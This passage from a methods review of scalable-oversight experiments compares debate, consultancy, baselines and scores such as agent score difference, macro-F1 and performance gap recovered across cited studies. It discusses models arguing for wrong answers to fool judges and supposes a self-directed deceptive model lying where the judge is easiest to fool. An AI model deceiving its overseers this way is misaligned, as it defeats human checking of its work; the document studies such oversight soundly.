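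Across three groups of questions, accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone, from 72.3% to 74.0% with the excerpts, and from 67.7% to 71.7% when the workers also saw the arguments. The excerpts helped, but the arguments added nothing and may have done some harm. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the respondents said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

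One possible explanation was that the two sides did not respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by adding a round of counter-arguments. They also selected the 16 best of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the excerpts, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant. Rewarding judges more strongly for abstaining when unsure did not produce a benefit either.

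Michael and colleagues then did not let the judge read the story at all. Their debaters were people, most of them with experience in competitive debating, and the judge could question them over several rounds. Software marked which quotations were genuine. In 91% of the debates, the judge's initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%, so the judges depended on the debaters. When people argued, judges' accuracy was ten percentage points higher after debates than after consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, a difference too small to show which was better. GPT-4 was much worse than the human debaters at finding useful quotations and at arguing for a wrong answer.

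Khan, Hughes and colleagues obtained a clear gain with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 16 versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive one. The judges saw only verified quotations and the debaters' arguments.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 76% |
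| People | 60% | 88% |

A GPT-4 Turbo judge that could read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time.

The results went from no gain in 2022 to gains of 28 percentage points in 2024, but hiding the story from the judge was only one of several differences between the studies. The 2024 study also had more skilled debaters, longer debates and a different comparison. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments and excerpts with judges who saw only excerpts. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, the unaided judge saw neither arguments nor quotations, so any benefit from the quotations counted as a gain for debate.

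### Results when nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues ran the same protocols on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. For three tasks, they hid an article from the judge, as in the earlier experiments. On the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these used text questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the sixth combined text and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

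On the tasks with a hidden article, debate made every judge more accurate than answering alone, except the weakest one, Gemma 7B. Letting the judge read the article worked better still. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
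| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate offered little or no benefit over direct answers when the judge was weaker than the debaters but not too weak. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. An experimenter who tried only one of these two judges could have concluded that debate does harm.

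Elasky and colleagues also showed the judge everything but used harder tasks and newer models. They first measured how often each model solved the problems alone. They then compared proposer–critic debate with open consultancy, scoring judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying right answers and for identifying wrong ones.

| Task | Overseen model and judge | Problems solved alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
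|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. Debate can therefore help a judge who already has all the information.

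Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at classifying answers as right or wrong, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. The gap in solving problems does not explain which pairs benefited, since on the code tasks the pair with the widest gap gained nothing and the pair with the narrowest gained the most. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general capability may explain part of the pattern.

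### Finding evidence or checking it

Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains in the hidden-text experiments came from retrieving evidence rather than from better verification. A judge who can't see a story benefits from any relevant quotation, even if the debate doesn't improve the judge's reasoning.

The strongest evidence for this comes from experiments that separated quotations from arguments. Parrish and colleagues' workers did best with excerpts and no arguments. Khan and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Any use of free text made it easier to argue for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because they considered that format more natural for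 human readers.

This explanation leaves out the opponent's role in choosing the evidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges were more accurate after debates. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent can supply the passage that a dishonest expert leaves out, which is still retrieval, but of a kind an overseer would need.

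Hidden-text experiments are therefore useful for studying situations in which the overseen model has read far more than the judge could, such as a search through thousands of documents. They also depend on the judge being able to verify quotations, because otherwise, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. A gain in such an experiment is weak evidence that debate would help someone check a long proof or program already in front of them.

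A designer can separate the two effects by adding a condition where the judge sees the quotations without the arguments. Asking the same questions with and without a hidden text also helps. Kenton and colleagues did this with GPQA, using one version with a hidden article that explains the answer and another with no article for either side.

### Rules for choosing a task

#### A reliable answer key

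Errors in the answer key can be mistaken for errors by the judge or the model. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked their debaters whether the official answer was correct. The debaters rated it as completely ambiguous 10% of the time and as probably or definitely wrong another 3%. From this, Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%. They blamed a bad question in 13% of the debates that the judge got wrong.

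Errors in the answer key do more damage as models improve. Suppose the key and the model are each wrong on 4% of yes/no questions, independently of each other. They will then disagree on about 7.7% of the questions, and the model will be right in half of those cases. A perfect judge would accept those right answers, so its catch rate would appear to be only 50%.

For programming tasks, the answer key is the set of tests used to check whether a program is correct. Elasky and colleagues chose CodeContests+, which adds tests to an older dataset, because its tests pass fewer faulty programs and reject fewer correct ones. Marking errors accurately is harder. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with mistakes marked by experts, includes cases where it is unclear where the error occurs, even to someone who knows both the right and the flawed answer.

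#### Enough wrong answers

On a saturated task, the overseen model gets nearly everything right, so the catch rate is calculated from only a few errors. Experimenters can avoid this by assigning a model to argue for the wrong answer or by using solutions with known mistakes, as in *FindTheFlaws*. The number of errors then doesn't depend on how good the current model is. But planted or collected mistakes may be easier to find than those a strong model makes on its own. *FindTheFlaws* proposes using adversarial training to produce errors more like those of a model trying to evade detection.

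#### A measured gap

The experimenter should measure the gap between judge and model with the same judges and questions as in the main experiment, because some judges may need no help. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two tasks, one of the five participants scored far above the others without assistance and beat the model's best result. On the reading task, this person scored 89% and the other four averaged 49%. The researchers excluded both high scorers from the results because they violated the assumption that the model knows something the judge does not.

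It is better to fix such a rule before collecting data, because dropping the strongest participants afterwards lowers the unaided average and can make the uplift look larger. The measurement should also cover the skill the protocol depends on. For a protocol with a critic, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest comparing how well the critic and the judge classify answers, as well as how many problems each can solve.

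#### A judge who has not seen the questions

A model that has memorised the answers is not a weak judge. The QuALITY stories in these experiments are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had seen them in training. This did not matter in their experiment because GPT-4 only argued and was given the text. They warned that an AI judge, however, might draw on its memory of the story.

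Khan and colleagues checked for this by giving the judge only the questions and answer options. It scored 48% with two options per question, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which gives no sign of contamination. The check must be repeated for every new judge, and it can miss knowledge that the judge recalls only after seeing a quotation from the story. Their human judges scored 60% on the same test, so people could apparently guess some answers from the wording.

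When no information is hidden from the judge, a high score without help may reflect either skill or memory, and the score doesn't show which. Questions written after the judge's training data was collected are safer.

### Datasets that models have outgrown

Most question sets used in experiments from 2022 to 2024 are now too easy for experiments in which the overseen model has to make its own mistakes. Kenton and colleagues included MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA among their tasks. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues described broad knowledge questions and graduate-level science as areas in which leading models succeed. They surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were either saturated or had unreliable labels. Leading models already performed at or above conservative estimates of expert performance on most of the *FindTheFlaws* datasets in March 2025.

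QuALITY leaves models little room to improve when they can read the story. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.5% in 2024, which equals the ceiling Michael and colleagues had estimated from flaws in the answer key. The dataset still works if the story is hidden from the judge, because the gap between judge and model then comes from the missing text, though contamination remains a risk. Older datasets can also be useful with a weak judge if the experimenter supplies the errors.

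The 2026 studies replaced these question sets with other tasks. Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, in which the solver must infer a rule from coloured grids. Carro and colleagues asked about little-known technologies. Zhou and colleagues used website requirements, which have no single right answer.

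The harder puzzles will not stay useful for long either. Opus 4.6, working alone, solved 60.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 set, which leaves about 47 wrong answers. With that many, a catch rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A model that solved 90% would leave only 12 wrong answers, and the standard error would double to about 14 points. A designer who wants to reuse the set should first count how many puzzles the current model still gets wrong.

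## Choosing baselines and a score

The same judge accuracy can count for or against a protocol, depending on the baseline. In the nine-task study by Kenton and colleagues (2024), debate beat random consultancy on every type of task. When nothing was hidden from the judge, though, debate hardly beat a weak judge answering alone, and when an article was hidden, debate did worse than a judge who could read the article. These comparisons test different claims, and the choice of score can also change the result.

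### The judge alone

If a judge does better with the protocol than without it, the protocol gave the judge something useful, but the comparison doesn't show what. In a hidden-text experiment, the quotations alone could explain the gain. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this the weak baseline problem. They think it also affects experiments without a hidden text, because nobody knows how to correct for the amount of "information" or "intelligence" that a stronger model passes to the judge.

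When the model writes its own answer, such as a program, "the judge alone" can mean two things, and Elasky and colleagues measured both. In one, the judge solved the problem itself, which mainly measures how hard the problem is. In the other, the judge saw the model's answer without any arguments for or against it. They consider this second baseline the closest match to the usual way of using a language model to assign rewards. It is also the better baseline for a claim about debate, since the judge already has the answer to check and lacks only the arguments.

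### Trusting the model outright

A judge who accepts every answer is as accurate as the model. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant model picked the right answer to 88% of questions about a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. A protocol that scores below the figure for its type of question gives users less accurate answers than they would get with no check.

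Beating this baseline is good evidence that a protocol is useful when someone is about to rely on an answer. A protocol that doesn't beat it may still be useful, because the baseline's score depends on the model's honesty and skill, and which of the two scores higher can quickly reverse, as in the invented 100-question example. The baseline also gets harder to beat with each new model, so a designer should report it for the exact model in the experiment.

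### Random consultancy

In random consultancy, the consultant argues for the right and wrong answers equally often, so the judge's accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of right answers accepted. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore has an accuracy of 50%.

This baseline is easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that beating it mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only one side, which is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues also call it weak for this reason.

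Random consultancy is a weaker baseline when the judge agrees with the consultant more readily. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time when used as a judge without further training. The consultant is right in only 50% of cases, so at least 22% of this judge's verdicts must be wrong, and its accuracy can't exceed 78%. Arnesen and colleagues add that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which limits its accuracy to 60%. Debate avoids this problem because the judge can't agree with both debaters. Part of debate's lead over random consultancy may therefore come from the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. To reduce this tendency, Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human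 verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies.

### Open consultancy

Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that researchers should let the consultant choose its side, and should check that debate improves on this simpler protocol. The consultant picks an answer and defends it, and its reward rises with the probability the judge assigns to that answer. If the truth is easier to defend than any falsehood, even a consultant inclined to deceive the judge has to argue for the truth to maximise its reward. If some falsehood is easier to defend, training pushes the consultant towards it.

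Roger uses a simple model to show that open consultancy could outperform debate. Suppose judges find true answers slightly more convincing on average, but their reactions to individual arguments vary widely and unpredictably. In a debate, the judge compares two noisy impressions and picks the true answer only a little more than half the time. In open consultancy, a consultant that knows only the averages always argues for the true answer, because that answer is more likely to convince the judge.

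The model assumes that an argument is equally convincing with or without the opposing argument beside it, which Roger admits is unrealistic. One commenter objected that this leaves out the main benefit of debate. A non-expert might find arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational equally plausible, and notice a problem only when comparing them. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but considered it an open question when and for which tasks this starts to matter.

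Experimenters also use "open consultancy" for two different measurements. Roger takes the trained consultant's choice as the final answer, so the score is the consultant's accuracy after training. Kenton et al. and Elasky et al. prompt a fixed model and score the judge's verdict. If the model wasn't trained against the judge, taking its choice as the final answer is the same as trusting it outright. A report should state whether the consultant was trained and whose answer was scored.

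A debate researcher defended random assignment in a reply to Roger. A judge who defers to a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90%, which leaves little room for differences between protocols. Under random assignment, deferring scores only 50%, so any accuracy above that must come from the judge's own knowledge or from the arguments. The researcher never meant random consultancy as a way to answer questions in practice, and thought that open consultancy should be compared with an equally open form of debate. Roger accepted random consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers who want to understand why debate works. Open consultancy is the fairer comparison for a claim that debate is the best way to use an untrusted expert.

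A baseline also needs a good prompt. In one of Elasky and colleagues' comparisons, a simpler judge prompt halved debate's lead over open consultancy, because the judge did better after consultancies while the debate scores hardly changed. An experimenter who puts much more work into the debate prompt than the baseline prompt will probably overstate the benefit of debate.

### Two consultants

A debate with two speakers gives the judge about twice as much text as a consultancy with the same number of rounds, and costs about twice as much to run. Arnesen and colleagues added two baselines that separate the effect of hearing a second side from the effect of the sides responding to each other. The questions were about stories hidden from the judge, and the accuracies are averages over models at different stages of training.

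| Protocol | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side, assigned at random | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two ratings averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with a second round in which each can reply | 77% |

Judges were nine percentage points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. The gap shrank to two points when judges heard from two consultants who never read each other's arguments. The remaining gap may not come from the debaters' replies to each other either, since the consultants had been trained to persuade a judge unopposed, while the debaters had been trained against an opponent. Judges were also as accurate in one-round debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-round debates.

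These results don't show that rebuttals are useless in general. The debaters were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the debaters failed to refute each other or the judge failed to use the refutations. But an experiment that compares debate only with single consultancy can't support the claim that debate works because opponents expose each other's errors.

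Elasky and colleagues instead used a second consultant that worked independently of the first and could defend the same answer. This matched the compute used in a debate but didn't guarantee that the judge would see an opposing view. On code problems, this baseline still did worse than debate. To rule out both extra compute and exposure to both sides as explanations for debate's advantage, a designer needs one baseline that uses as much compute as debate and another that presents both sides without an exchange.

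### Expert supervision as the ceiling

The baselines described so far show whether a protocol beats a simpler alternative. A ceiling shows how much room for improvement remains. In the original sandwiching design, the ceiling is a model that experts have supervised. In experiments that hide a text from the judge, it is usually the same judge with access to the text. Kenton and colleagues wrote that matching this ceiling would be strong evidence for debate, but debate did not match it in their experiments.

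Matching an expert ceiling supports the claim that the protocol could replace experts on this kind of task, but it does not show that the protocol would work on tasks no expert can check. Experts also make mistakes, so a good protocol with a strong model could score above the ceiling. If the experimenters score everything against an answer key, errors in the key lower both the protocol's score and the ceiling.

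### Agent score difference

The agent score difference proposed by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gives no credit to OpenTrust, their protocol in which the judge always believes the model. The score starts from the model's incentives. The experimenters run the protocol twice on each yes/no question. In one run they instruct the model to argue for the true answer, and in the other for the false answer. After each run, the judge states a probability that the model's answer is right. Let *p*(true) be the judge's belief in the true answer after the model has argued for it, and *p*(false) the judge's belief in the false answer after the model has argued for that. The agent score difference is

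ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying model with probability 0.6, ASD = log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, using natural logarithms. The model scores higher by telling the truth, but the judge still believes most lies. Under OpenTrust, the judge believes everything, so both probabilities are 1, ASD = log 1 − log 1 = 0, and the model has no incentive to be honest.

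The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge assigns a probability of zero. In their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore used a version based on the Brier score:

ASD = −[(*p*(true) − 1)² + *p*(false)²] + [*p*(true)² + (*p*(false) − 1)²].

Multiplying out the brackets cancels all the squares and leaves

ASD = 2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)).

This version runs from −2 to 2. The example with 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.4, and OpenTrust again scores 0.

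#### What the experiment found

The experiment used 100 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong solution to each. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku argued with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 argued without one.

Besides debate and consultancy, the experiment included a protocol called Propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one side and can't ask questions. It stands in for a simple form of RLHF. For the judge alone, the model earns a score for agreeing with whatever the judge already believes. Averaged over the arguing models, the results were:

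| Protocol | ASD (Brier version) | Average belief in the truth, calculated from the ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 81% |
| One-sided argument (Propaganda) | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

The last column helps to interpret the scores. If the model argues for each side equally often, the judge's average belief in the truth is (*p*(true) + 1 − *p*(false))/2, which equals one half plus a quarter of the Brier version of ASD. By this measure, debate raised the judge's belief in the truth by only three to five percentage points over the judge alone. With 100 questions and one judge model, a difference of this size is weak evidence.

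The same calculation shows that ASD is closer to the older experiments than it first appears, because its Brier version contains the same information as the judge's average belief in the truth under random assignment. ASD gives OpenTrust a zero for the same reason that a judge scores 50% in random consultancy by believing every consultant. Consultancy is still at a disadvantage under ASD, because the judge hears only one side in each run. The advantage of ASD is that it puts every protocol on one scale and makes the incentive to be honest explicit.

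Consultancy scored far below the one-sided argument, even though judges could question the consultants. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. This is plausible, but the consultants also had a different prompt, in which their sole goal was to convince the judge. The one-sided arguers had the same prompt as the debaters, which mentioned an opponent. To isolate the effect of the questions, the experimenters would have to give both groups the same prompt.

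#### What the score leaves out

ASD corrects for the overseen model's accuracy but not for the judge's knowledge. A judge who knows every answer and ignores the arguments gets the maximum score of 2. The judge alone scored 1.24 here because the problems were easy, so the debate score means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

The score also combines two errors that a designer may want to separate. If the judge gives plain verdicts instead of probabilities, the average of *p*(true) is the share of right answers accepted, and the average of *p*(false) is one minus the catch rate. An ASD of 0.8 could then mean that the judge accepts every right answer and catches 40% of the wrong ones, or that it catches every wrong answer and accepts only 40% of the right ones. Reporting both averages distinguishes these cases.

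The models in the experiment lied because they were instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models simulating dishonesty reasonably well. A model that deceives on its own initiative might choose to lie on the questions where the judge is easiest to fool. An average over all questions would hide this, and a single piece of vulnerable code that passes review could be enough for a catastrophe. Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores as well as its average. With 100 questions, however, the worst scores are very uncertain.

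To estimate how a protocol will fare with stronger models, they also define an expected agent score, which measures how well a model persuades the judge. It averages the model's score over the two sides, weighted by how likely the model is to argue for each. They assume the model is more likely to choose a side that earns it a higher score. More persuasive models had a higher ASD in debate and the one-sided argument, but there was no clear trend in consultancy. Each trend rests on only five combinations of model and tools, which is too few for a forecast.

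### Accuracy, macro-F1 and Matthews correlation

ASD requires the experimenter to assign sides. When the model instead chooses its own answers, the judge's verdicts fall into four groups: right answers accepted, right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. The common scores all summarise these four counts, but differ in how they treat unequal numbers of right and wrong answers.

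Accuracy counts all correct verdicts together, so it depends mostly on how the judge does on the larger group, whether that is successes or failures. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that people who deploy AI agents should care most about the false-pass rate, the share of failures that the judge passes, which is one minus the catch rate. It recommends reporting this rate alongside the judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes, and breaking down the results by the fluency of the agent's output and the difficulty of the task. The breakdown by fluency is useful because an agent can look successful when it has failed.

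*Macro-F1* gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The F1 score for wrong answers is

2 × wrong answers rejected / (all wrong answers + all rejected answers).

The F1 score for wrong answers is high only if the judge rejects most wrong answers and most of the answers it rejects are wrong. The F1 score for right answers is high only if the judge accepts most right answers and most of the answers it accepts are right. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

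*Matthews correlation* is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two yes/no variables, here whether an answer is right and whether the judge accepts it:

(right accepted × wrong rejected − right rejected × wrong accepted) / √(all right × all wrong × all accepted × all rejected).

It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge who is always wrong. If the judge accepts everything, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is set to 0 by convention.

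The two protocols in the invented 100-question example get the following scores. The ASD row assumes that the judge would accept and reject assigned answers at the same rates.

| Score | Trusting the model | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 82% | 84% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| ASD (Brier version) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.85 |

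Trusting the model does best on accuracy, and protocol B does best on the other three scores. Macro-F1 is harder to interpret than the other two because a useless judge doesn't score zero. A coin toss would score about 0.43 on these questions, so protocol A's 0.50 is barely better than chance. This is obvious from Matthews correlation, where a coin toss would score about zero.

Both macro-F1 and Matthews correlation change with the overseen model's accuracy, even if the judge's behaviour stays the same. If the model were right 97% of the time instead of 85%, and the judge under protocol B still accepted right answers and caught wrong ones at the same rates, macro-F1 would fall from 0.70 to 0.58 and Matthews correlation from 0.41 to 0.23. Most rejected answers would be right, because there would be so few wrong answers to reject. These scores therefore suit comparisons between protocols on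 the same set of answers, as in Elasky and colleagues' main experiment. For comparisons between overseen models, the catch rate and the share of right answers accepted are safer.

No single score can show how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, and macro-F1 and Matthews correlation have no parameter for it. A designer who knows how harmful each type of error is can multiply that harm by the number of errors of that type, then add the two results. This total is more relevant than any standard score.

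### Performance gap recovered

The *performance gap recovered* comes from research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and may end up better than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure three things. Weak performance is the accuracy of a small model trained on correct labels. That model then labels new examples, a strong model trains on those labels, and its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance. Finally, the strong ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. The score is

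PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the supervisor's errors did not reduce the strong model's performance. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the PGR was typically about 0.5. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged the strong model to trust its own confident predictions raised the PGR to nearly 0.8. For predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the PGR was usually only about 0.1. These models are old, but papers still use the formula, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

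Burns and colleagues distinguish this research from scalable oversight, which tries to improve the supervision itself. They leave the supervisor weak and hope the strong model generalises beyond the supervisor's mistakes. The formula can also be used in oversight experiments, where the weak baseline might be the unaided judge and the ceiling a judge with full information.

The share of the gap that a protocol recovers depends heavily on the ceiling. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiment, debate raised the language model judge's accuracy from 48% to 76%. That 28-point gain is 63% of the 44.5-point gap to a judge who could read the story and scored 92.5%, but 54% of the 52-point gap to a perfect score. If the ceiling were a weaker expert who scored 80%, the same gain would be 88% of the gap, so an experimenter can make a protocol look better just by choosing a poor ceiling.

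A small gap between the weak model and the strong ceiling makes the score unstable. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a case in which the strong ceiling on GSM8K was only 7.4%. The gap can't exceed 7.4 points, so a one-point change in accuracy moves the PGR by at least 13.5 points. In two other cases, the weak model did better than the ceiling, so the PGR is invalid and the results table leaves those cells blank.

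The PGR can also be negative, which happens when the strong model does worse than its weak supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found this in image classifiers for 11 of the 19 kinds of image corruption it tested. Averaging PGRs over many tasks can be misleading, since a single task with a tiny gap may contribute a very large positive or negative number.

Experimenters can also inflate the score by using the answer key to decide when to stop training. Burns and colleagues found that this raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with a stopping rule that used only the weak labels. They call it cheating, because nobody would have the key in the situation the experiment represents. The same problem arises when experimenters choose a debate prompt or a number of rounds by its score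 on the test questions.

### Matching the baseline and score to the claim

Whichever score a designer chooses, publishing the four counts of verdicts, or the three accuracies behind a PGR, lets readers calculate the alternatives.

| Claim | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol helps the judge | The judge alone, with the same evidence where possible | Uplift |
| Debaters' replies to each other help | Two consultants arguing for opposite answers | Difference in judge accuracy on the same questions |
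| A critic improves verdicts on answers the model chose | Open consultancy, and a judge who sees only the answer | Macro-F1 or Matthews correlation, with the catch rate and the share of right answers accepted |
| The protocol rewards honesty more than lying | The judge alone, and a one-sided argument | Agent score difference, with both of its probabilities |
| Checking the model is better than trusting it | Accepting every answer | Total cost of both kinds of error, or accuracy if they cost the same |
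| The protocol can replace experts on this task | The unaided judge as the floor and expert supervision as the ceiling | Performance gap recovered, with the three accuracies behind it |

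## Separating the protocol's effect from the strength of the models

A baseline shows what a protocol adds for one judge and one overseen model. With another pair, the same protocol may add much more or nothing. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) changed only the judge, debate without hidden information helped one of four judges and hurt two. To measure how far a result depends on the models, an experimenter can use a crossed design, which runs every combination of judge, overseen model and protocol on the same questions and compares protocols only where both models stay the same.

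### An invented two-by-two table

The following numbers are invented. A weak judge and a strong judge each answer the same questions, both alone and after a debate between the same two debaters.

| Judge | Alone | With debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Strong | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Gain from the stronger judge | 15 points | 7 points | |

Suppose one team publishes the 55% and another team, a year later and with a newer judge, publishes the 72%. Readers might credit debate with the 17-point improvement. If we replace the judge first and then add debate, the new judge adds 15 points and debate adds 2. If we add debate first, it adds 10 points and the new judge adds 7. Because debate's effect depends on the judge, we need the full table, not just the two published numbers, to see both effects.

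The matching regression has one term for each change and one for their combination. Let *S* be 1 for the strong judge and 0 for the weak one, and let *D* be 1 with debate and 0 without it. Then

accuracy = 55 + 15 × *S* + 10 × *D* − 8 × *S* × *D*.

The last coefficient, the interaction, means that debate adds 8 points less for the strong judge than for the weak one. The 10 is debate's effect for the weak judge only, because the weak judge is coded as 0. A regression without the interaction would give an average debate effect of 6 points, when the effect is 10 for the weak judge and 2 for the strong one.

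Debate might add less for the strong judge simply because it has fewer errors to correct. Logistic regression partly allows for this by modelling the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), instead of the accuracy *p*. On this scale, debate adds 0.42 for the weak judge and 0.10 for the strong one, so the interaction remains.

Interactions are harder to measure than simple effects because all four cells contribute error. With 400 questions per cell and independent verdicts, the standard error is about 3.4 points for the weak judge's 10-point gain and about 4.7 points for the interaction. An interaction of −8 points would not reach the usual threshold for significance. Asking the same questions in every cell usually reduces these errors, because differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out.

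With more judges and several overseen models, the regression becomes

log-odds of a correct verdict = constant + judge + model + protocol + judge × protocol + model × protocol + judge × model + question.

The question term accounts for some questions being harder than others. The judge × model term captures pairs that do unusually well or badly together, for instance because they make the same mistakes. A stronger overseen model gives fewer wrong answers, which changes the mix the judge sees, so it is better to fit the regression separately to verdicts on right answers and verdicts on wrong ones. The fit to verdicts on wrong answers models the catch rate.

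### A real two-by-two table

Elasky and colleagues ran a small crossed design on their code problems. Qwen3.5-122B wrote the programs, defended them and criticised them, and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged. The researchers then had Qwen3.5-122B judge the same transcripts. Varying the judge this way takes little compute because only the final verdict has to be generated again, but it works only if the judge asks no questions during the debate. The scores are macro-F1.

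| Judge | Sees only the answer | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

Debate's lead over open consultancy fell from 14.0 points with the smaller judge to 3.3 with the larger one, and both leads are statistically significant. The larger judge did 11 points better than the smaller one after consultancies but hardly better after debates. The larger judge is the same model as the debaters, so the second row is useful for comparison but doesn't test a weaker judge supervising a stronger model.

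The judge's prompt matters almost as much as the judge's size. The original prompt included instructions to distrust the model's defence of its answer and to work through an example before deciding. The simpler prompt halved debate's lead for the smaller judge to 7.3 points and left a lead of only 1.9 points for the larger judge, which is not significant. Across the four combinations of judge and prompt, the lead ranged from 1.9 to 14.0 points. Most of this variation came from the baseline, since the debate score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847.

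A simpler prompt does not help every judge. For gpt-oss-20B, it lowered scores in all four formats, by 2.4 to 6.9 points. Unreadable verdicts may explain part of the drop, because the software could read only 87% of the verdicts given after debates, down from over 99%. Experimenters who change the judge should check that unreadable verdicts are not mistaken for bad judgment.

### When a critic helps

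In Elasky and colleagues' main experiment, debate beat open consultancy for three of the five pairings of an overseen model with a judge, one on code and two on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each judge saw the same answer under every protocol, so a difference in scores reflects what the judge read about the answer.

For the other two pairs, the differences were close to zero. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting true gains of about 3 points for the gpt-oss pair and 5 points for the smaller Qwen pair, so it rules out large benefits for these judges but not small ones.

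#### Compute and rebuttals

Extra computation probably does not explain debate's gains on code. Adding a second consultant changed macro-F1 by +2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair, which is not significant, and by −5.6 points for the smaller pair. Only the larger pair's result tests this explanation, because debate had no lead with the smaller pair. Elasky and colleagues did not run this control on the puzzles.

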